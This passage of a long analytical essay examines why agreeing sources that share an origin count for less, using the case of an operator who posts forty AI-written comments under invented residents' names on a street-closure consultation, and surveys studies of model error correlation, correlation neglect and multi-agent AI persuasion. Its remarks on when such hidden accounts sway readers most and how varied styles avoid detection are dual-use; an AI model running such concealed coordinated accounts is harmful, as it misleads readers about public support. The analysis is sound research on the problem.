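where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from N. With p at 60%, a majority of eleven is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If everyone copies one voter, it stays at 60% however large the group. When p is below one half, larger groups do worse, and the probability sinks towards 0.

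Dependence can make extra votes redundant, and it can also make a group less competent than its members are individually. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* discusses this observation and applies jury theorems to disputes among philosophers. Suppose three commenters are all right on 40% of questions, and two of them are wrong on the other 60%, with each pair wrong equally often. Each commenter is right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only 40% of the time.

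### Followers who would have agreed anyway

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether a novice who hears experts disagree should side with the larger group. One of his examples is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once the novice has heard the guru, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence, even though each of them is as reliable as the guru. Likewise, a rumour doesn't become more credible when another person repeats it uncritically.

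His argument uses the odds calculation. Suppose a first person, X, has asserted a claim and a second person, Y, agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds by

P(Y agrees | X asserts it, and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts it, and it is false)

A blind follower agrees every time, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement is evidence for X's claim only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right.

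In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) accepts that relying on the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but replies that Goldman's principle is "not in general true". Coady finds the examples unconvincing, thinks the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption, and offers a qualified defence of relying on numbers. The cancellation is hard to fault, because if the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1. How often real followers meet that condition is more open to dispute, since people usually have some reason for following the person they do.

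Jennifer Lackey developed this thought in 2013, and Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains it with a logic exam. Anna and Beth give different answers, and Chad copies Beth's. A cheat who can see all three papers might think that Chad's answer adds no evidence. Lackey would say that it does if Chad double-checked Beth's answer, or considered whether she was any good at logic before he trusted her. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence. If Chad merely parroted Beth, Lackey agrees that his answer adds nothing, but she attributes this to his irrationality and sees no need for a general rule against counting dependent opinions.

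Barnett thinks the rule is needed after all, because agreement can be worthless even when everybody is rational and nobody copies. In his example, millions of people judge a chick's sex by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody misapplies. Even if they have never met, when they all say that the chick is male, an onlooker should be 90% confident, the same as if only one of them had said so. On his account, the value of their agreement depends on whether the onlooker could have known beforehand that they would agree. By that test, if the thirty residents who consulted one chatbot all got the same traffic forecast from it, the council should count their reports as one forecast.

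Language models can answer the same question differently each time because they choose their words partly at random. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty from hers, and he is usually right if she is. But his answer adds no evidence for anyone who has seen Beth's, since the only new information in it is about the die. Similarly, random variation among the forty comments is not a sign of separate thought.

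When people share a source, they usually depend on it only partly. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language overview of the debate, imagine two experts who base the same belief on one new book. Each uses their own expertise to judge the book, so a novice has more reason to believe them both than to believe either alone. Likewise, two residents who read the same council leaflet may each have compared it with what they see from their windows. *Value of independence between experts* attributes the benefit to the range of criticism, since groups that examine a hypothesis from more critical viewpoints are less likely to accept it in error. The forty accounts don't provide this benefit, because they share one viewpoint and nobody has asked them to criticise.

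### What a check adds

An operator could answer that the accounts do more than copy, because the AI checks each claim before repeating it. Lackey and Barnett would both agree that a genuine check adds something. Barnett supposes that Chad finds and corrects half of Beth's mistakes. If an AI with the same skill checks 100 claims from a source that is right 60% of the time, it passes all 60 true claims and 20 of the 40 false ones. The check therefore raises the probability that a claim it passes is true from 60% to 75% (60 out of 80).

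If forty accounts run the same check, the same twenty false claims get past all of them, and the probability that a claim is true is 75% whether one account repeats it or all forty do. If the forty checks made unrelated errors, almost no false claims would get past all of them. The gain comes from differences between the checks, and there are few when one model runs them all under one set of instructions.

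Checking with a second model may help less than its different brand suggests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. Each grading model overrated less accurate models, because it marked a wrong answer correct wherever it had made the same mistake. Some especially inflated the marks of models from their own company. An AI that instead checks a claim against the council's traffic count can still misread the figures, but it is not relying on its own memory to catch its mistakes.

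One comment could convey whatever value the AI's check has by saying what the AI checked and against what. In Barnett's exam example, an onlooker who learns that Chad vetted Beth and found her reliable has a reason to trust her answer, even if Chad is ill and misses the exam. If he took the exam and copied her answer, that would add no further reason. An operator who hides the AI must also hide the check or attribute it to residents who never made it, so readers see the claim repeated without a true account of how it was checked.

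### From forty accounts to 1.4 voices

Complete copying and complete independence are both rare. For everything in between, there is a formula that comes from survey statistics. Suppose N people each estimate something, their errors have the same variance σ² (a measure of spread), and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

An average of M independent estimates has variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of voices:

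M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This is N when ρ is 0 and falls to 1 when ρ is 1. For values of ρ in between, it never exceeds 1/ρ, however many voices there are.

| Error correlation (ρ) | 10 voices | 40 voices | 1,000 voices | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If the forty accounts use one model and their errors correlate at 0.7, they are worth about 1.4 independent voices. If each account uses a different model and the correlation falls to 0.4, they are worth about 2.4. Another 960 accounts would add almost no information, though the total at the top of the page would be much higher.

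The residents' agreement is also worth less than that of sixty independent people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the same holds for the sixty residents, they are worth between three and nine independent voices on a factual question such as collisions. The forty accounts still add less per comment, but there were already far more commenters than independent voices before any AI arrived. None of this applies to what the residents want, where each of the sixty counts in full.

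The formula describes only the error of an average. Two groups with the same ρ can still differ in how often their majorities are wrong, as the example of the three commenters showed, so the effective number can't simply replace the number of commenters in the odds calculation. A single correlation also doesn't show what caused it. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, point out that shared evidence, conferring and a shared background can all produce the same pattern of agreement. In the street example, the accounts may agree because they all rely on one traffic count, because they answer each other, or because one company trained the model behind them all. A second traffic count would help in the first case but not in the third.

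Pilditch and colleagues also warn that independence isn't always worth more. If an instrument might be producing random noise, repeated readings that match are some evidence that it isn't, and this can outweigh the benefit of trying a second instrument. Similarly, an AI that gives the same answer ten times may be consistently wrong, but it is probably not guessing at random. A reader who knows that one model gave all ten answers can infer this, but a reader who thinks they came from ten neighbours will draw a different conclusion.

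### Measured similarity between models

The value of 0.7 comes from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, trade in a simulated prediction market, where the price of an answer reflects how much the traders believe it. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and each offered one right answer and one wrong one. The copies' errors correlated at 0.70. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, while a single copy working alone did so 70.2% of the time. That difference is within the margin of error, so the market may not have been worse than one copy, but it was not noticeably better. Adding traders did not help either, as accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with five, ten, twenty or forty of them.

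Begin and colleagues then compared four small models from different developers. Errors from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.68 on average, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The correlation between different models was 0.40. They also gave ten copies distinct roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, which an operator might do anyway to make accounts look like different people. This lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 and raised the effective number of voices from 1.6 to about 2. Making the models choose words more randomly lowered the correlation further, but accuracy dropped to 62% at the most random setting.

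Much of the similarity seems to come from preference optimization, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers that evaluators prefer. In a 70-billion-parameter model, that stage raised the error correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68% to 78%. People who consult the model get better answers after this training, but anyone who polls forty copies has even less reason to be impressed that they agree. The experiments covered only two-option questions and models of up to 70 billion parameters, and Begin and colleagues acknowledge that a test about misconceptions may exaggerate the correlation.

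Kim and colleagues covered far more models, but measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, models that were both wrong matched 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same basic design matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that switching to better models won't solve the problem, though these percentages are not values of ρ and can't be used in the formula.

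Forecasting is closer to what a council has to do. Spiro asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and at 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

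That is probably too strong, because Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters who know nothing and put roughly 50% on every question will both be about 0.5 too high when the answer is no and about 0.5 too low when it is yes. Their errors will correlate almost perfectly even though they have no source in common. So part of the 0.77 reflects questions that nobody could have answered with confidence, and the figure can't be used as the correlation among questions with the same answer.

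Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models later gave. But the models and the community were both moving towards the truth, and Spiro found no clear influence after allowing for this. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it could easily have missed a real one. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy the three models, since they are unusually skilled and scored much better than any of them, but readers of a consultation page may have more reason to.

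### The choice of baseline

Whether models are too similar depends heavily on what they are compared with, as the best-known study of their similarity shows. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. They scored how close pairs of responses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For the metaphor, most of the 25 models wrote that time is a river.

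The score of 0.8 looks so high partly because it was compared with randomly paired responses, mostly to different requests, which scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to one request will resemble each other more than answers to unrelated requests do. They took pairs of responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so an effect remains. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* itself describes the random pairs as "not a matched baseline".

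Neither paper measures how varied people's answers would be, which is the comparison that matters most. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human answers, but left the results out because they suspected that language models had written most of them. They conclude that the evidence doesn't establish the hivemind, but they don't claim that it is unreal. They also acknowledge that the models' answers were concentrated, with the image of time as a river, which people have used since Heraclitus, appearing in 80% of the 750 time metaphors that they collected from newer models. Rewording the request produced more varied text and made the most common idea less dominant, but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas. An operator who asks for forty different comments may therefore get forty wordings of only a few points.

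The same problem affects studies of wrong answers. If some questions are hard for everybody, models will tend to fail together even if nothing else links them. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues, including Garg, had used. When they allowed for question difficulty, most of the excess agreement on Helm disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. Some excess agreement remained on HuggingFace, where it tracked the models' developers and families.

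The only way to estimate how hard a question is for models is to see how many models get it wrong, so the estimate depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked independent, because every mistake they shared made the question seem hard. The similarity reappeared when the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Every measurement of monoculture therefore depends on the analyst's judgment about how much agreement to expect.

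Whether shared failure comes from the models or from the questions matters less to someone reading comments than it seems. Suppose that half of all questions are easy, so that any commenter gets them right 90% of the time, and half are hard, with a success rate of 30%. The average is 60%, as before, and the commenters' errors on any given question are independent. A baseline that allows for difficulty would show no monoculture. But if ten commenters agree and the reader can't tell whether the question is hard, the odds that they are right are about 12 to 1, instead of 58 to 1. The reader has to discount the agreement because of the shared difficulty, whoever the commenters are. Jo and colleagues' result bears instead on whether forty AI comments deserve a larger discount than forty human ones, and the evidence from the leaderboards on that is mixed.

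### When there are no errors to correlate

All these calculations apply to sources that are sometimes wrong, but the AI comments about the street are accurate. A source that is always right has no errors to correlate, so ρ is undefined. A reader who knew the source was always right would need to read only one of the forty comments. A reader who doesn't know this and mistakes the forty comments for forty separate judgments becomes more confident than the evidence justifies, but because each statement is true, the mistake brings the reader's beliefs about those statements closer to the truth.

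Accurate statements can still mislead readers about how much evidence there is. Suppose collisions in the next town fell from nine to six in the year after its closure, and that such a fall is twice as likely if closures work as if they don't. A reader who started at even odds should move to 2 to 1, or 67%. But if five accounts each report the fall in different words, without naming the town, the reader may think it happened in five towns, which would justify odds of 32 to 1, or 97%. All five comments are true, but together they can make the reader too confident in a conclusion that none of them states. Naming the town or citing its figures would prevent the mistake, whoever wrote the comments.

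Accurate sources can also share omissions. Suppose there are ten equally weighty facts about the closure, five in favour and five against, and each should multiply or divide the odds by 1.5. Someone who starts at even odds and learns all ten ends up back at even odds. Someone who learns only the five in favour ends up at 1.5⁵, or nearly 8 to 1, without having read a false statement. If forty residents each mention one of the ten facts at random, the chance that nobody mentions the longer bus journeys is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If one operator runs all forty accounts and decides to leave the buses out, that chance is 100%. Readers who think they have heard from forty neighbours may reasonably assume that any serious drawback would have come up by now, but they are mistaken because the operator has hidden that the accounts are under common control.

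Real residents do not choose which facts to mention so randomly. Those who favour the closure will tend to mention its benefits, and an organised campaign of real people can leave out the bus times as completely as AI accounts can. The thirty residents who consulted one chatbot may also repeat its omissions unintentionally. In each case, the harm comes from how many comments rely on the same selection of facts. Concealment makes it worse because readers who know that an advocate chose the facts can look for the other side. A single AI account that posts both the collisions and the bus times does not cause this harm, even if it is unlabelled.

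Finally, because readers can't confirm that a source is always right, miscounting the voices affects how they treat a source that sometimes errs. Suppose a source is right about 95% of claims and posts through forty accounts. Out of 100 claims, readers will see all forty accounts agree on 95 truths and five falsehoods. Forty independent people with the same reliability would almost never all be wrong together, so readers who believe they are hearing from forty such people should be nearly certain of every claim, including the five false ones. Readers who realised that the accounts shared a source could justifiably be 95% confident in each claim, so the damage depends on whether people notice.

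## Whether people notice that agreeing sources are not independent

Readers of the street consultation can't see that one operator runs forty of the accounts, and they might not discount those accounts even if they could. When psychologists have shown people several articles, posts or friends' guesses that openly rest on one source, people have often given them no less weight than the same number of separate ones. Researchers call this correlation neglect, which means treating related sources as if each were separate evidence.

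### One expert, cited four times

In the best-known demonstration, *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 American adults invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four articles predicting that the economy would keep improving and one predicting that it would not, each citing a different expert. A second group read the same five articles, but the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. The expert's name stood out in blue underlined text, like a link. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would improve.

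People who had read four optimistic articles were more confident than people who had read one article on each side, by 15 points if the articles cited four experts and by 13 points if they all cited the same one. The 2-point difference could be due to chance.

Forgetting the sources doesn't explain this. When participants later picked the cited experts out of a list of ten names, they did far better than chance, and the group that had seen one expert four times did best. Even among people who identified every source correctly, four experts produced about the same confidence as one.

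Readers might have had a good reason, though. Journalists may check an expert before quoting them, so an expert whom four journalists quote could be unusually good. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the articles with essays about a Swedish tax policy by students, who can't vouch for an economic forecast, and told participants that the students were instructed to cite sources. Every supporting essay also contained the same six facts, reordered and reworded, so the second, third and fourth essays added no new information. Four essays citing one source still left readers 11 points more confident than a single essay did, and only 1 point less confident than four essays citing four sources. The forty AI comments may reword only a few points, so they could have a similar effect.

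Reminding people about the sources helped a little. In a further experiment, participants had to identify the cited experts before giving their rating, and the gap between four experts and one was 3 points. When the researchers left out the highest and lowest fifth of the ratings in each group, they found that participants partly discounted the repeated expert, and they found the same when they repeated the experiment.

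Yousif and colleagues also asked a new group beforehand which they would find more believable, several articles with separate sources or several that shared a source. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference and 16% chose the shared source. Those who had chosen separate sources then read the articles. Compared with one article on each side, four experts raised their confidence by 20 points and one repeated expert raised it by 14. The gap of 6 points was not statistically significant, so Yousif and colleagues conclude that people fall for the illusion even after rejecting it in principle. But the comparison had only about forty people in each group, too few to detect a gap of that size reliably, so some of them may well have discounted the repeated expert.

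### A bear at the high school

In the last of these experiments, people did discount the repeated source. The articles now reported that someone had seen a bear on a high school campus, and the sources were students who said that a bear was or wasn't there. Four articles citing four witnesses raised confidence by 23 points over one article a side. Four articles citing one witness raised it by only 4 points, which could have been chance. (A small excess did show up once the researchers dropped the extreme ratings.)

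So people don't simply count articles. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for questions whose answers are hard to know, such as where an economy is heading. Another possible reason is that readers of the bear story can tell that a reporter repeating a sighting didn't see the bear, whereas a reporter repeating a forecast may have thought about whether it was any good. If so, readers discount repetition when they can tell that the people repeating a claim have added nothing to it.

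The street consultation contains both sorts of claim. If five comments said that a cyclist fell at the junction on Tuesday and named the same witness, readers would probably realise that there was only one witness. They would find it harder to see that five predictions about traffic came from the same forecast.

### When separate sources look separate

Readers who were as confident in one expert as in four may have given the one too much credit or the four too little. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes argued in 2022 that readers had given the four too little. Economists often use the same data, so a sceptical reader could doubt that four of them had reached their views separately.

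UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes a test of this using tweets about election polls. Some participants read a scenario in which the pollsters clearly worked independently and used different data. They found agreement between several polls more convincing than one poll repeated several times, so people can tell the difference if someone explains it. This makes the readers in the 2019 study look more sensible, since they may have been suspicious of all the experts, but it doesn't explain why four essays with the same six facts should persuade them more than one essay.

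Outside the laboratory, people usually aren't told whether sources are independent. In *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2022) used imitation social media posts in which people reposted either the same study or different ones. Readers ignored the difference unless the posts made clear that the study had shaped the poster's opinion, and even then the difference had only a very small effect.

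A small average effect can hide large differences between people. To check for such differences, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, had each participant judge 60 claims, such as "Narcissists are more politically engaged". Participants rated each claim, read four posts about it and rated it again. In a third of the trials, all four posters agreed and cited different sources. In another third, they agreed and cited the same source. In the rest, two posters were on each side. After exclusions, 75 people remained.

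All but three participants moved further when four posters agreed than when the posters split two against two, typically by 23 points. But when the four agreeing posters cited different sources, people moved only 2 points further on average than when all four cited the same one. About 70% of participants showed no sensitivity to this difference. Another 22% gave more weight to separate sources, by about 9 points. The remaining 8%, or about six people, were more persuaded when all four posters cited the same source, also by about 9 points.

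These differences seem fairly stable. Each person took part on two days, and among those who were sensitive to the sources, results from one day predicted results from the other quite well. The group's later article, *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, used the same design with 78 American adults and again found that almost everybody moved towards the consensus. Of these adults, 23% consistently preferred separate sources.

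The 60 claims also tested the explanation that Yousif and colleagues gave for the bear. Some claims were knowable, meaning that somebody could have witnessed the answer or an expert could check it. Others were forecasts or matters of taste, such as whether flying is a better superpower than invisibility. People moved further towards a consensus when a claim was knowable, but they were no better at distinguishing separate sources from shared ones. This counts against the idea that knowable claims make people more careful about where agreement comes from.

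### Ten posts instead of four

Most of these experiments showed people only four agreeing voices. Four articles might cite the same expert by coincidence, but ten start to look odd. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) showed 132 people posts from invented news outlets about genetically modified crops. Participants read one post on each side, then nine more in favour, in batches of three, and gave a new rating after each batch. The supporting posts each cited a different expert for some participants and all cited the same expert for others.

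After the first batch, confidence had risen about equally in both groups. It then kept rising among people who saw new experts but stayed level among those who kept seeing the same name. The pattern was the same among 146 other people who read posts opposing the crops. When asked directly, people strongly preferred agreement between different experts.

This is the best evidence that ordinary readers notice a shared source without help, but the design favours that result. The researchers removed about 11% of participants, mostly for failing checks on which experts they had seen or how many posts there were, whereas the people scrolling through posts in ordinary life include those who would fail such checks. Both experiments also used a single topic on which few people have firm opinions.

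Readers in the study noticed that sources were not independent because the same name kept appearing. An operator who hides behind forty invented names removes that cue. To readers, the comments look like the posts that cited a new expert each time, where confidence was still rising after the tenth.

### Friends and urns

Experiments with coloured balls, unlike questions about economies and crops, have an agreed answer to how confident a person should be. Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Sensitivity to Evidential Dependencies in Judgments Under Uncertainty*, told participants about two urns, one with 100 red balls and 20 blue, the other with 100 blue and 20 red. Several "friends" each looked at a ball from one of the urns and guessed which urn it was, and the participant judged how likely the friends were to be right.

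If three friends draw separate balls without conferring and all say "red", the odds on the red urn are 125 to 1, but if they all looked at the same ball, the odds are only 5 to 1. The dependence is subtler when the friends draw separate balls but hear each other's guesses first. A sensible friend who has heard two others say "red" will say "red" even after drawing a blue ball, so a listener learns nothing new from the third guess.

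According to Xie and Hayes, an earlier study by Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum found that people gave more weight to friends with separate balls than to friends who shared one. But in two of its three experiments, people treated friends who had heard each other's guesses the same as friends who had not. Xie and Hayes tried harder to bring out a difference by using up to seven friends, asking for a judgment after every guess and, in a second experiment, paying people for accuracy. Participants were still mostly insensitive to whether the friends had heard each other.

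In their third experiment, Xie and Hayes sorted people by whether they thought independent guesses were worth more. Those who did gave independent guesses more weight, roughly in line with the mathematics. The researchers conclude that only a minority of people reason this way.

People can mistake agreeing comments for independent ones even when no AI is involved. Residents on a consultation page can usually read earlier comments before they write their own, like the friends who hear each other's guesses. Readers who miss the dependence between real neighbours are unlikely to infer it between neighbours invented by an AI.

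### When it makes sense to count a shared source twice

The example with the balls leaves out the fact that, in real life, people choose their sources. If several people separately examine an expert and decide to rely on her, their choices are evidence that she is good. Alister and colleagues (2024) suggest this as a possible reason why some people might prefer a shared source, and a small calculation shows when this reasoning holds.

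Suppose that good experts are right 95% of the time and poor ones 50%. Before quoting an expert, each journalist makes a separate check, which 90% of good experts pass and 30% of poor ones. A reader who starts at even odds on a claim should then have the following confidence that it is true:

| What the reader sees | If half of all experts are good | If one expert in twenty is good |
|---|---|---|
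| One article citing one expert | 84% | 56% |
| Four articles citing the same expert | 94% | 86% |
| Four articles citing four experts who agree | 99.9% | 73% |

In both columns, four articles that cite one expert are stronger evidence than a single article, so readers are right to gain some confidence from them. When good experts are common, four articles that each cite a different expert are stronger still. But when good experts are rare, most experts who pass a single check are still poor, so a reader should prefer one expert who has passed four checks to four who have each passed one. The six or so people in Alister and colleagues' study who preferred a shared source may have reasoned this way, particularly as every post explained how the source had persuaded its author.

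People also seem to be right to treat agreement as a sign of competence when the sources are independent and unbiased. In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier use simulations to argue that under these conditions, people whose estimates converge tend to be more accurate and more competent. In six experiments with 1,197 people in the UK, participants drew the same conclusion about informants who agreed.

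Both defences hold only if separate people made separate judgments, but one operator decides what all forty accounts cite. A reader can therefore reason correctly about shared sources and still be misled, because the operator has hidden that the accounts share an operator.

Thirty residents who each consult the same chatbot are only partly independent sources. Each decided separately to trust the chatbot, and those decisions are weak evidence that it is reliable if the residents had any way to judge it.

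### Groups of AI agents

In the experiments so far, the apparent authors were journalists, students, social media users and friends. Other studies have tested whether people go along with several AI agents that agree with each other.

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to separating the effect of the number of speakers from the effect of what they say. Just over 90 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. Everyone read the same prepared arguments, either from one agent or from several taking turns.

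People who faced three agents that disagreed with them moved about half a point towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while people who faced one disagreeing agent moved slightly away from its position. The same arguments were more persuasive when spread over three speakers, and participants who faced several agents reported more pressure to agree. Five agents did not persuade people more than three did, and some participants held more firmly to their own views in response.

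The groups had only about thirty people each, and the number of agents made a difference on just one of the two topics. The group that faced five agents was also six or seven years younger on average than the others, which makes any comparison with it less reliable because Song and colleagues found that younger people were more susceptible.

In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) looked at how agreement works over time. They had 127 people in the UK and US each chat with three agents about a question of fact and a question of values. For some participants, all three agents disagreed throughout. For others, one agent disagreed while two took the participant's side. For the rest, one agent disagreed at first and the other two later joined it.

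Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, report that on factual questions, participants changed their opinions fastest and most when three agents unanimously opposed them, and least when only one agent dissented. On questions of value, the arrangement of agents made little difference. Participants who saw agents come to agree one by one ended up more confident than those who faced a lone dissenter, and Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like growing evidence. The changes of opinion were not necessarily improvements, because the agents opposed whatever the participant believed, even when the participant had started with the right answer.

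Accuracy is easier to judge in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), where 348 people each made 50 predictions about whether someone earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years or would want a second date. After each prediction, participants saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their answer. The advisers were simple prediction models, each right exactly 70% of the time. They were related sources because they were all built from the same 500 past cases, though they often disagreed.

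Three advisers helped more than one on two of the three tasks. On incomes, for example, final accuracy rose from about 71% with one adviser to 74% with three. Five advisers helped no more than three. Unanimity influenced people most. When a panel of three opposed their prediction about incomes, they switched 84% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 44% if it was split. People switched less often on the other tasks, but the pattern was the same.

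Unanimous panels were usually right, so following them was often sensible. But among people who started with the correct answer about someone's income, only 21% on average kept it when three advisers agreed on a wrong answer, compared with 60% when only two of the three were wrong. A single dissenter in a panel of five also made people less likely to switch answers on the reoffending and dating tasks, but had no clear effect on the income task.

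That last result limits how far these experiments apply to the street. Thirty residents there have written comments against the closure, so the comments readers see are not unanimous. The forty accounts turn an even split into a majority, which should have a weaker effect than unanimity. The technique would be more effective on a page where few residents had commented, or on a detail that none of the thirty had disputed, such as where the diverted traffic will go.

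### What hiding the common source would change

None of these three experiments set out to pass off AI agents as people. Song and colleagues told participants that they would be talking to AI agents, and Tsuchiya and Baba presented every adviser as an AI. Lee and Lee describe theirs as a study of how people respond to groups of AI agents.

Evidence that people conform to several agents they know are machines doesn't show that they would conform even more to accounts they take for neighbours. Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier work in which people conformed less to robots than to humans on simple visual tasks, but conformed more to robots when the task was uncertain. They also gave some of their own AI advisers photographs, human names and a conversational tone. Participants found these advisers more human-like, but followed them about as often as the plain ones. This tested whether a human manner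 makes a known AI more influential, not whether people are more influenced when they believe a person is speaking.

Some of Lee and Lee's participants thought the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, suspected that they were coordinating, and held on to their own opinions more firmly. Hidden agents could provoke the same reaction if their operator were careless. A more careful operator would vary the style of the comments, which would remove this clue even though the comments still came from one source.

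The experiments suggest that people sometimes discount related sources when they can see the relation, such as one witness behind four reports, one ball in front of three friends, or one name in ten posts. An operator who invents forty names hides that relation. But concealment can remove only the discount that readers would otherwise have made, which is often small. It was 2 points in the experiment on Japan's economy, but 19 in the one on the bear. Hiding the source might have changed nothing for the 70% of people in Alister and colleagues' study who ignored shared sources even when they were visible. Most of the extra confidence in these readers would come from the number of comments, and disclosure would do little to reduce it.

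The harm probably grows with the number of accounts. Readers who saw one expert's name repeated stopped gaining confidence after about four supporting posts, while readers who saw new names kept gaining it. Nobody in these studies read forty comments, so we can only guess how much the gap would widen.

None of these experiments directly tests the effect of concealing a common source. Song and colleagues varied the number of agents but always disclosed that they were AI. Yousif and colleagues varied the number of experts but always displayed their names, and readers got the expert's view through four apparently separate authors. To test concealment, researchers could show all readers the same accurate comments under many human names and tell only half the readers that one operator's AI had written them. Any difference in confidence between the two halves would be the effect of concealment.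 A third group could read the same number of comments written independently by different people.

Readers in such a test would also need to estimate how many residents favour the closure. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion also affects judgements of how popular an opinion is, but their ratings, like those in the other experiments, mostly measured belief in a claim. People might be quicker to correct an estimate of support than a forecast, since it is easier to see that forty comments from one operator are not the views of forty residents.

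The wording of the disclosure would matter too. If each of the forty comments carried an AI label, readers would know that no resident wrote them, but not that they all came from one operator. Readers could still think that forty different systems wrote the comments, or that forty people each asked a chatbot for help. To discount the comments because they aren't independent, readers would need a notice saying that one operator runs all forty accounts.

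## How persistent or selective voices move a group's opinion

Residents who read the comments about the street closure also talk to each other, so a view one of them picks up from an AI account can reach neighbours who never open the consultation page. Mathematical models show how a group's opinion may shift when some participants never change their position, or report only the evidence that suits them, even if everything they write is true.

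### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the best-known of these models in 1974. Each person's opinion is a number, and in every round people replace it with a weighted average of the opinions around them, including their own:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion after t rounds, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1. If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, opinions normally converge. The people at each end of the range eventually listen to someone further from that end, so the range shrinks.

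Suppose that 0 means "against the closure" and 100 means "for", that the residents average 50, and that the AI accounts stay at 100 whatever anyone writes. Residents give 10% of their weight to the accounts and divide the rest equally among themselves. In each round, their average moves a tenth of the way towards 100, so 0.9ᵗ of the initial gap remains after t rounds. After seven rounds, 48% of the gap is left and the residents' average has risen to 76. After fifty rounds, their average is almost 100, because the accounts are the only participants who never move.

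Few people are that pliable. In the 1990s Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen introduced a version, described in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), in which people stay attached to an initial view:

xᵢ(t + 1) = θ xᵢ(0) + (1 − θ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

In the notation of *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), θ is a person's stubbornness. Someone with a θ of 0 behaves as in DeGroot's model, and someone with a θ of 1 never moves. Suppose every resident has a θ of 0.3 and gives the accounts 10% of the remaining weight. That leaves 7% for the accounts and 63% for the residents. When the residents' average x stops changing, it satisfies

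x = 0.3 × (starting average) + 0.07 × (accounts' position) + 0.63 × x

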